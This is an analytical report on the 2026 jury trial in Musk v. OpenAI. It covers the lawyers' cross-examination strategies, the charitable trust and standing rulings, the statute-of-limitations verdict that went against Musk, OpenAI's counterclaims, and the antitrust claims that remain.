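Musk sued only after becoming a competitor. He incorporated xAI in March 2023 and days later backed a six-month pause on developing AI more advanced than GPT-4. Weeks after that, his personal lawyer demanded internal records from OpenAI without mentioning xAI, which Musk did not announce until July. Savitt told jurors, "What he cares about is Elon Musk being on top."

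The evidence about xAI mainly damaged Musk's credibility, since a bad motive for suing does not disprove a breach. It also supported OpenAI's argument that a court should not help someone who has done the same thing he is complaining about.

### Savitt's cross-examination of Musk

Savitt questioned Musk on 29 and 30 April. The Information reported that when Musk misremembered the early days, Savitt corrected him by reading from Musk's own emails. Musk objected that the questions were "designed to trick me".

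Savitt questioned Musk about the investments in OpenAI's for-profit company in 2019 and 2021. Musk said he had not minded them because they capped investors' returns. When Savitt pressed him on whether a cap was enough, Musk said it depended on how high the cap was, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). This was one of Savitt's more useful lines of questioning because Musk had now accepted outside investors in principle and was objecting only to the terms.

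Savitt also asked about a summary of terms that Altman had sent Musk in 2018, before OpenAI set up the company. Courthouse News reported that Musk said he had read only the headline, which advised investors to think of their money as a donation, and not "the fine print". Savitt suggested that this differed from Musk's earlier sworn testimony. If Musk had the terms in 2018, not reading them was a poor excuse for not knowing what OpenAI planned.

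Savitt did not dispute that AGI could be dangerous. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes him arguing that Musk cared at least as much about profiting from it as OpenAI's team did. He asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that his meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. He got Musk to confirm that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI were all for-profit businesses, and that xAI had not open-sourced its latest models. But when Savitt asked why Musk had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI, Musk replied, "I did. I created OpenAI." The Mendocino Voice (2026) called this Musk's best moment.

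Observers disagreed about who did better. Lopatto (2026), in *Meet the lawyer who beat Elon Musk — twice*, found Savitt mild and his questions mostly easy, and thought Musk made himself look unreliable by forgetting what he had told his own lawyer the same day. Local News Matters' *The fight gets underway* called the first week generally good for Musk. It said Savitt had some success but landed "no knockout blows", partly because Musk broke Savitt's rhythm by giving long answers to yes-or-no questions.

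### Eddy's cross-examination of Zilis

Zilis testified on 6 May. Eddy repeatedly compared her answers with her deposition and used her testimony to show how much Musk knew after he left the board. Around the time he left, Zilis had asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly to keep information flowing", and he said yes. Savitt had already confronted Musk with the exchange, according to WRVO (2026).

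Documents that Eddy put to Zilis showed that Musk knew about the for-profit subsidiary and considered investing in it. He declined but said he was "supportive in spirit". LawFuel's claim that this "gutted the timeline Musk needed" goes too far, because Musk's side admitted that he knew about the subsidiary and dated the breach to the 2023 Microsoft deal. The messages about keeping information flowing are also limited evidence. Zilis said she did not discuss her board work with Musk after joining the board in 2020. California Insider's *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that she answered "Certainly not" when asked whether passing him information was part of her job as a director.

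Zilis's vote as a director to approve the 2023 deal was probably more damaging to Musk. Her approval did not bind him, but she was close to him and said she had joined the board because she believed in the mission, so it is hard to explain why she would have voted for the deal if it was plainly a theft.

Zilis helped Musk on another point, Altman's candour. She said she was uneasy when OpenAI considered a large energy contract with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. They had disclosed the interest and did not vote, but she called the proposal "super out of left field".

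Eddy answered the attacks on Altman's honesty by asking jurors to compare him with Musk. In closing, she called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates" and said that all the documents supported Altman. She exaggerated, because Altman's 2017 email about the nonprofit structure and parts of Brockman's journal supported Musk. Her comparison was fairer on the narrower question of whether anyone else remembered a promise to Musk.

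### How the same facts served two defences

Eddy told Litigation Daily that the timing defence "largely overlapped" with the defence on the merits. She said that Musk knew the mission would take many billions of dollars, and had pushed for a for-profit company that he would control, years before he claimed that OpenAI had promised to keep its for-profit arm small.

This evidence suggested that Musk never believed he was funding a permanent nonprofit with at most a small business attached. OpenAI could also argue that even if a large for-profit company violated the terms of his gifts, Musk had known for years that OpenAI was building one and could have sued much earlier. Jurors could accept the evidence without deciding which argument it proved.

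This put Musk in an awkward position. He had stopped making quarterly donations, and in 2020 he stopped paying OpenAI's rent because, he said, he no longer trusted Altman after the exclusive licence to Microsoft. To explain these decisions he had to say he had been suspicious, but if he had been too suspicious, he should have sued sooner. He answered that Altman had reassured him and that he did not know enough to sue until the 2023 deal. The distinction is reasonable, because people often distrust a business partner before they have grounds for a lawsuit, but it left Musk arguing about how much he had suspected in each year.

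### OpenAI's counterclaims

On 9 April 2025, a year before trial, OpenAI filed two counterclaims against Musk and xAI. The first was for unfair competition under California law. The second was for tortious interference with prospective economic advantage, which means wrongfully disrupting business relationships that would probably have brought a benefit.

OpenAI accused Musk of a "campaign of harassment, interference, and misinformation". Its examples included his posts to more than 200 million followers, the demand for records, and the withdrawn state lawsuit. It said that in November 2023 he had shared a letter, purportedly from unhappy OpenAI employees, that was widely recognised as a hoax. It also alleged that he privately urged investors to stay out of Stargate, its data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank.

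Both counterclaims rested on the $97.4 billion bid of February 2025. OpenAI used the rest of Musk's campaign against it to show motive and to argue that he would do something similar again unless a court stopped him. This was sensible because American law broadly protects public criticism and lawsuits, even hostile ones.

OpenAI called the bid a sham because Musk's letter included no evidence of financing and none of the investors had examined the business. It alleged the price was a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction. It also relied on a television interview with Ron Baron, one of the investors. Baron said he had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price, and suggested the bid was meant to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.

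Musk's lawyers replied that the bid was serious and that OpenAI would have known this if it had looked closely, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files countersuit against Elon Musk's 'bad faith' attacks* (2025). Baron's remarks are the best evidence against that reply, but Baron was a minor investor who admitted doing little work on the offer. The supposed joke about the price proves little, because a buyer can choose a silly number and still mean to pay it.

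OpenAI's clearest losses were the cost of legal and financial advice on the bid and the time its staff spent responding. Its claims about investors, employees and customers were vaguer, and it alleged only that the bid "may ultimately raise" its cost of capital. It asked for restitution, damages, punitive damages and an order against further interference. In August 2025 the judge allowed the counterclaims to proceed, as The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims* reported.

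### Microsoft: no knowledge of any conditions

Cohen could leave OpenAI's lawyers to dispute that a charitable trust existed and that Altman and Brockman had breached it. Microsoft's team concentrated on knowledge, assistance and timing, the three elements Jurata named.

Cohen said Microsoft had investigated OpenAI extensively before investing and had never heard of what he called Musk's "Forever Nonprofit" idea. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave supporting testimony on 11 May. Jurata asked him whether Musk had contacted him to object to the partnership's announcement in 2019, the exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020 or the $10 billion investment in 2023. Nadella said no each time, and added that he and Musk had each other's phone numbers.

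Microsoft could have learned of conditions on Musk's donations from OpenAI or its founding documents, so Musk's silence did not prove that Microsoft was unaware of them. Microsoft plainly knew that it was dealing with a nonprofit that had a public mission. But Musk had to prove actual knowledge of a breach, and Microsoft could know about the mission without knowing that a particular deal violated a donor's terms. Nadella's answers made actual knowledge hard for Musk's lawyers to prove.

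### Microsoft: whether it helped a breach

Cohen argued that Microsoft could not "substantially assist in something it wasn't even involved in", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*. He called Microsoft "a responsible partner every step of the way" and said its investments and OpenAI's growth had fed each other in a "virtuous cycle".

Nadella testified that the arrangement was commercial from the start and that Microsoft was never making charitable gifts, Quartz (2026) reported. He described a real risk for Microsoft, which could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and so had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He said the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world".

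Molo used Nadella's cross-examination to show how much Microsoft expected to gain. A January 2023 memo to its board projected a $92 billion return on its total $13 billion investment. Nadella confirmed the figures but said the return could just as easily have been zero. He also acknowledged that he did not know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants it had made or any research or open-source technology it had produced.

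Microsoft's case was weakest on whether it had helped in any breach. Cohen could fairly say that it had no part in the founding or in Musk's departure, but it was a party to the 2020 licence and to the 2023 deal at the centre of Musk's claim. If the jury had found that deal to be a breach, Microsoft could hardly have denied helping. It would have had to argue that it did not know of the breach and that Musk sued too late.

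### The tweet

Microsoft's defence that Musk sued too late relied mainly on a post by Musk. On 22 September 2020 OpenAI announced that it had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Two days later, in a Twitter thread complaining about the licence, Musk wrote that it seemed "like the opposite of open" and that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

In a short cross-examination, Cohen had Musk acknowledge earlier testimony that he was "literal" and meant what he said, then showed him the post. Musk agreed that he had meant it, but said Altman had afterwards reassured him that OpenAI was still pursuing its mission and free to release its technology. Cohen asked nothing more. Musk had admitted meaning a post written well before the cut-off date that Microsoft was arguing for, and further questions would have given him a chance to explain it away.

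The post helped Microsoft more than it helped OpenAI because Musk had named Microsoft and complained about its influence. Musk could still argue that being annoyed about a licence was different from knowing that Microsoft had helped breach a trust. The post is also consistent with Nadella's testimony. It was evidence of what Musk thought in 2020, and it did not mention any conditions on his donations, so Nadella would not have learned of any even if he had read it.

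Cohen warned jurors at the start that they would not hear much from him. He told Litigation Daily that the only relevant questions for most witnesses were whether Microsoft had been involved in an event and whether anyone had told Microsoft about it. Lopatto (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't want any of this*, compared Cohen's opening statement to an advertisement for Microsoft's products, and admitted that by the third week she had become very fond of the company. In his closing argument, Cohen pointed out how little Microsoft had featured in the trial, told jurors, "I think you all know why that is," and ended with "Just remember the tweet."

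### The winners' account of their strategy

The defence lawyers described their strategy in interviews after they won, and their account probably makes the trial sound tidier than it was. Jurata said his team had built its case, including its choice of witnesses, "completely" around the elements the jury had to find. Cohen said everything his team did in court had to connect to one of three themes: Microsoft knew of no breach, it was a responsible partner, and the claim was late.

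Savitt would not discuss details of the case with Lopatto in June because Musk was appealing, but he did talk about method. He said a lawyer facing a witness as formidable as Musk has to know every relevant document, avoid being drawn into a fight and still be ready to depart from planned questions when an answer creates an opportunity. He thought lawyers should nearly always present events in chronological order, and that the order had been "exceedingly important" in this case, which depended on what Musk knew and when.

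Some of the lawyers' statements to Litigation Daily claimed more than the jury decided. Eddy said the evidence supported her argument on both timing and the merits "and the jury agreed", but the jury ruled only on timing. Savitt said his side had managed "not only to win the case, but to win the narrative". Cohen was more modest, saying Microsoft's lawyers had come "to win the verdict, not the news cycle".

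## The points in dispute and how the court ruled

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the main disputes several times before the trial, but most of her rulings left them open. She never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. She let him sue as a donor, allowed his damages expert to testify, and left the jury to decide when he should have known he had a case.

### Whether the gifts created a trust

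Musk's lawyers argued that the founders' emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation showed that he had given money for a specific charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyers said there was no evidence that anyone had sought his donations on those terms. The judge first weighed these arguments in March 2025, when Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the conversion. To get it, he had to show that he would probably win, that he would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favoured him, and that the injunction would serve the public interest.

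In her order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence and called the emails "highly suggestive". But Musk had no contract or gift document, and some evidence implied that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called his chance of success "a toss-up", which was too low for an injunction.

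Her other findings favoured Musk, if a trust existed. She thought it fair to keep OpenAI in its existing form for a short time, because Altman and Brockman had renounced any intention of using it to enrich themselves. Federal courts in California can also grant an injunction when the applicant raises only "serious questions" about the merits, if the balance of hardship tips sharply in the applicant's favour. A toss-up on the merits seems to raise such questions. The judge described this easier test but did not explain why Musk failed it, perhaps because her findings on hardship assumed the trust that he still had to prove.

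The motion did get Musk an offer from the judge to try the charitable trust claim in the autumn of 2025. She thought the full case was unlikely to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. She later set the trial for March 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*, and it began that April.

On 1 May 2025 the judge dismissed Musk's claim that the emails amounted to an express contract, but let the trust claim and an implied contract claim continue, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2025). The state suit had relied on a similar contract, so the ruling makes Toberoff's decision to withdraw that suit look better. The implied contract claim was not among the four claims remaining against OpenAI's side by April 2026.

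OpenAI and Microsoft tried again to avoid a trial by seeking summary judgment. In January 2026 the judge refused, leaving for trial whether a trust existed and whether it had been breached. She also found "considerable evidence" that Microsoft had actual knowledge of wrongdoing "beyond vague suspicion", Bloomberg reported. The ruling helped Musk, but it meant only that a reasonable jury could find for him. She rejected his separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself. That claim required at least a quasi-contractual relationship between Musk and Microsoft, meaning dealings close enough to a contract that a court could order repayment.

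By the end of the trial, the dispute over the trust had narrowed to how specific Musk's purpose had been. The judge told jurors that a gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for specific purposes, but not if it is for general ones. Her example, as reported in Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026), was a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease rather than to the hospital generally. Musk said his purpose was to develop AI safely, as open source, and without enriching anyone. OpenAI said he had given general support.

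The hospital example probably favoured OpenAI. A hospital does many things, so a donor who names one disease has clearly restricted the gift. OpenAI had been founded for a single mission, so a gift for that mission looked much like a gift to OpenAI generally. Musk therefore had to rely on the narrower terms, open source and nonprofit status, but those were the terms on which OpenAI had its best evidence, which came from his own emails. The jury never decided whether Musk had restricted his gifts.

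### Whether Musk could enforce a trust

OpenAI's lawyers argued that even if there was a trust, Musk had no standing to enforce it because he had left years earlier and had no interest in OpenAI's assets. Whether he had standing depended partly on which version of American trust law the judge followed. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. Under its newer Restatement of trust law, a person who gives property to create a charitable trust can sue to enforce it, which the older one did not allow.

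Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer version in a footnote to the March 2025 order, citing "the modern trend in that direction" and California authorities that had adopted it. She found Musk's standing sufficient "for purposes of this motion" and refused to dismiss the claim. Her ruling made standing depend on the first dispute, because a donor is a settlor only if the gift creates a trust.

Musk and Zilis brought a claim on OpenAI's behalf over its directors' alleged self-dealing. They lost because California law allows only the attorney general, people he authorises, and the charity's own directors, officers and members to bring such claims. The attorney general had not answered their request for authorisation.

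Horwitz objected that any failure by OpenAI would have harmed the public, not Musk, and the way Musk's own lawyers described the harm gives that objection some support. At the injunction hearing, they complained that OpenAI had raised tax-subsidised money and then moved the resulting technology into for-profit companies. The judge asked whether they meant that people should not take a tax deduction for money that a nonprofit then converts to for-profit use. They agreed, and she accepted that this would do "significant and irreparable harm". But the subsidy came from taxpayers, and the attorney general ordinarily represents them. Letting a donor sue is still useful when public officials are slow or unwilling to act, which is roughly how Toberoff saw the situation in 2024.

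Toberoff had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join as a plaintiff. When Bonta did not respond, Musk's side named him as a defendant in the November 2024 complaint. In April 2025, Bonta declined to join the suit.

That October, neither Bonta nor Delaware's attorney general objected to OpenAI's restructuring. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's attorney general sent a letter of non-objection. OpenAI wanted jurors to know this, and Musk's lawyers asked the judge to keep it out. She mostly sided with Musk in a March 2026 pretrial order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. OpenAI's witnesses could say that they had negotiated with both offices, but not what the offices had decided.

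She reasoned that the press releases were hearsay and that Musk's lawyers would have no one from either office to question in court. The California memorandum stated that it had "no impact on any other case". The ruling was important for Musk because jurors might otherwise have assumed that the responsible officials had already cleared OpenAI. Those officials had reviewed a 2025 restructuring, and their decision not to oppose it did not settle whether OpenAI had misused Musk's gifts before then.

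### When the time to sue ran out

The judge gave jurors a separate cut-off date for each claim, found by counting back from the day Musk sued:

| Claim | Defendants | Date sued | Time allowed | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
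| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

A claim was late if Musk knew, or should have known, before its cut-off date that he could bring it. Microsoft's cut-off is later than the other three-year cut-off because Musk did not sue Microsoft until he expanded the complaint in November. He first pleaded breach of charitable trust in the same complaint, but the judge counted that claim from the original August filing, presumably because courts usually treat a new claim about the same events as part of the original filing. A cut-off three months later would probably not have changed the result.

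OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019, more than two years before the earliest cut-off. Microsoft relied on his tweet of September 2020, nearly fourteen months before its own cut-off. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the judge had twice refused to end the case on this ground, first when OpenAI moved to dismiss and then at summary judgment. Musk had presented a different timeline, and she thought a jury should choose between the two.

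Musk argued that OpenAI did not complete the breach until the 2023 Microsoft deal, or at least that he did not know about it before then. In closing arguments, Molo called that deal a "horse of a different color" from Microsoft's earlier investments, Piedmont Exedra reported. The deal gave Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits.

Musk described his growing suspicion as having three phases, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer (2026) described this account as failing to hold the jury's attention, and noted that his old tweets and emails suggested he had felt the same way years earlier. The account also left little margin on unjust enrichment, because he said he reached his conclusion about OpenAI in late 2022, only a few months after the cut-off.

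Molo's argument was strongest if the wrong was a matter of degree, because a charity is allowed to own a business, and that business could take over the charity years after opening. His side weakened this argument by complaining about earlier events, such as the 2020 licence.

Before trial, Musk's lawyers wanted to use a former OpenAI executive's posts from May 2024 to show that Musk had no reason to discover the change sooner. The judge excluded the posts because Musk had already said that in 2023 he concluded OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture and hired lawyers to investigate.

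### The verdict and the argument over what it meant

The verdict form had eight questions and put timing first, so that a finding for the defendants on timing could end the jury's work at once, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). Both sides had agreed to the form, The Ringer reported. The nine jurors began deliberating on the morning of 18 May 2026 and returned within two hours, finding unanimously that every claim had been filed too late.

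Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding immediately. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public (2026). She added that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" because a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she expected an appeal to be difficult because the question was factual. Appeal courts reconsider questions of law but generally defer to the trial court on the facts.

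Musk said in a post that the judge and jury had ruled only on "a calendar technicality" (*Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Molo was more restrained, telling Daily Journal that he was disappointed by the verdict on a "technical" defence and that the jury had made no finding on breach of charitable trust, where he thought his evidence was strong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also described the verdict as "essentially on a technicality".

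Savitt told reporters outside the courthouse, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one." He said the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor, and that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts".

Savitt was right that the jury had decided something substantial. Both sides had spent much of the trial on what Musk knew and when, and to find the claims late, the jurors had to reject Molo's argument that the 2023 deal was what gave Musk a case, so "calendar technicality" is a poor description of their decision. But Savitt went too far on motive. A claim is late if the claimant should have known about it earlier, so the jurors could reach their verdict without finding that Musk had deliberately waited, or that he did so to hurt a rival. They also didn't have to decide whether he ever had a valid claim. Molo's statement was the most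 accurate of the three, apart from the word "technical".

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Musk also attacked Gonzalez Rogers, calling her a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as "a fig leaf". Little supports this. She had twice refused to dismiss the case as filed too late and had kept the attorneys general's decisions from the jury, both of which helped him. His own lawyers had agreed to a verdict form that put the question of timing first.

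### What the court could have awarded

If Musk had won, the judge would have decided the remedies without the jury. Before trial, OpenAI and Microsoft tried to exclude the main opinions of Musk's damages expert, Wazzan, who calculated the $134 billion figure. They said he had picked convenient factors, followed no accepted method, and failed to separate the gains from each alleged wrong.

Gonzalez Rogers let Wazzan testify. She wrote that the issue was whether his method was unreliable or lacked a sufficient basis in facts and data, not whether she agreed with him. He had explained how he arrived at Musk's share of the nonprofit's value, and the defendants could attack his choices in cross-examination. She thought the lack of a standard method was excusable because valuing a donor's contribution to a technology startup was novel.

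Wazzan's method was still open to serious criticism. He relied partly on the share that Musk would have held in a for-profit company the founders discussed in 2017, and on Musk's current share of xAI. Musk's stake in a company he started himself is weak evidence of what he contributed to OpenAI. The 2017 figure was also a problem because it came from the same negotiations OpenAI was using to argue that Musk had never insisted on a nonprofit.

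Microsoft also objected that Wazzan had not worked out which of its gains came from its own misconduct. The judge rejected this because someone who aids a wrong can be liable for all of it, including what others did. She left the question of double counting until after the trial, noting that Musk could not recover the same money twice.

On 17 April 2026, ten days after Musk promised not to seek money for himself, the judge questioned whether she had the authority to grant the remedies he was asking for. Atkins (2026), in *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears*, reported that she was frustrated with both sides and criticised their "constantly shifting" positions.

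She never had to resolve those doubts. The remedies hearing began while the jury was deliberating, with Wazzan as the first witness. He had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to say there was a verdict.

### The claims outside the verdict

The trial covered only part of the lawsuit. The judge had put the antitrust claims on hold so that the charitable trust claim could go first. She had already addressed parts of them in March 2025, when Musk and xAI asked for an injunction against OpenAI's alleged demand that investors not fund its rivals.

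She held that Musk personally had no standing to bring that claim, because any harm was to xAI. She also found that xAI had offered almost no usable evidence. It relied mainly on three news articles and could not produce a declaration from any investor. Altman denied the allegation in a sworn declaration, saying certain investors had been told only that they would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information if they made active investments in a competitor. The judge also noted OpenAI's argument that xAI had raised over $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, which made irreparable harm hard to believe.

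The judge dismissed a related claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had unlawfully shared board members. Reid Hoffman had sat on both boards, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee, had attended OpenAI's board as a non-voting observer. Both had left OpenAI's board before Musk made the claim, and the judge saw no real evidence that either would return.

In August 2025 she dismissed other claims that Musk had rewritten after earlier defeats, this time without permission to try again, according to The American Bazaar. In the same order she let OpenAI's counterclaims proceed, without deciding whether their accusations were true.

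Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, reported that as soon as the verdict was in, both sides turned to the antitrust claims and a possible second phase of the trial. He thought three weeks of testimony about fierce competition in AI would make the claims harder to prove. The judge said one lesson of the trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry."

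She then appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims, any counterclaims and everything else that had not reached final judgment (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 1 July 2026). FedArb (2026), the dispute-resolution company running the mediation, said later in July that he had also been conditionally appointed special master, a person to whom a judge assigns specified parts of a case.

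On 10 July, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims. The order was a procedural gain, but they doubted that the claims would succeed, given the judge's scepticism and the defence Microsoft had presented at trial.

Musk's companies have brought other cases against OpenAI that are easy to confuse with this one. In June 2026 another judge, Rita Lin of San Francisco, dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Her decision did not affect the charitable trust claim or OpenAI's counterclaims.

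Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal, and Swift reported that his lawyers were already preparing to. To appeal before the court resolved the remaining claims, he would need the judge either to enter a separate final judgment on the claims the jury had considered or to certify a legal question for an interlocutory appeal. The appeal court would also have to accept an interlocutory appeal. That kind of appeal suits disputes about the law, but Musk had lost on a question of fact.
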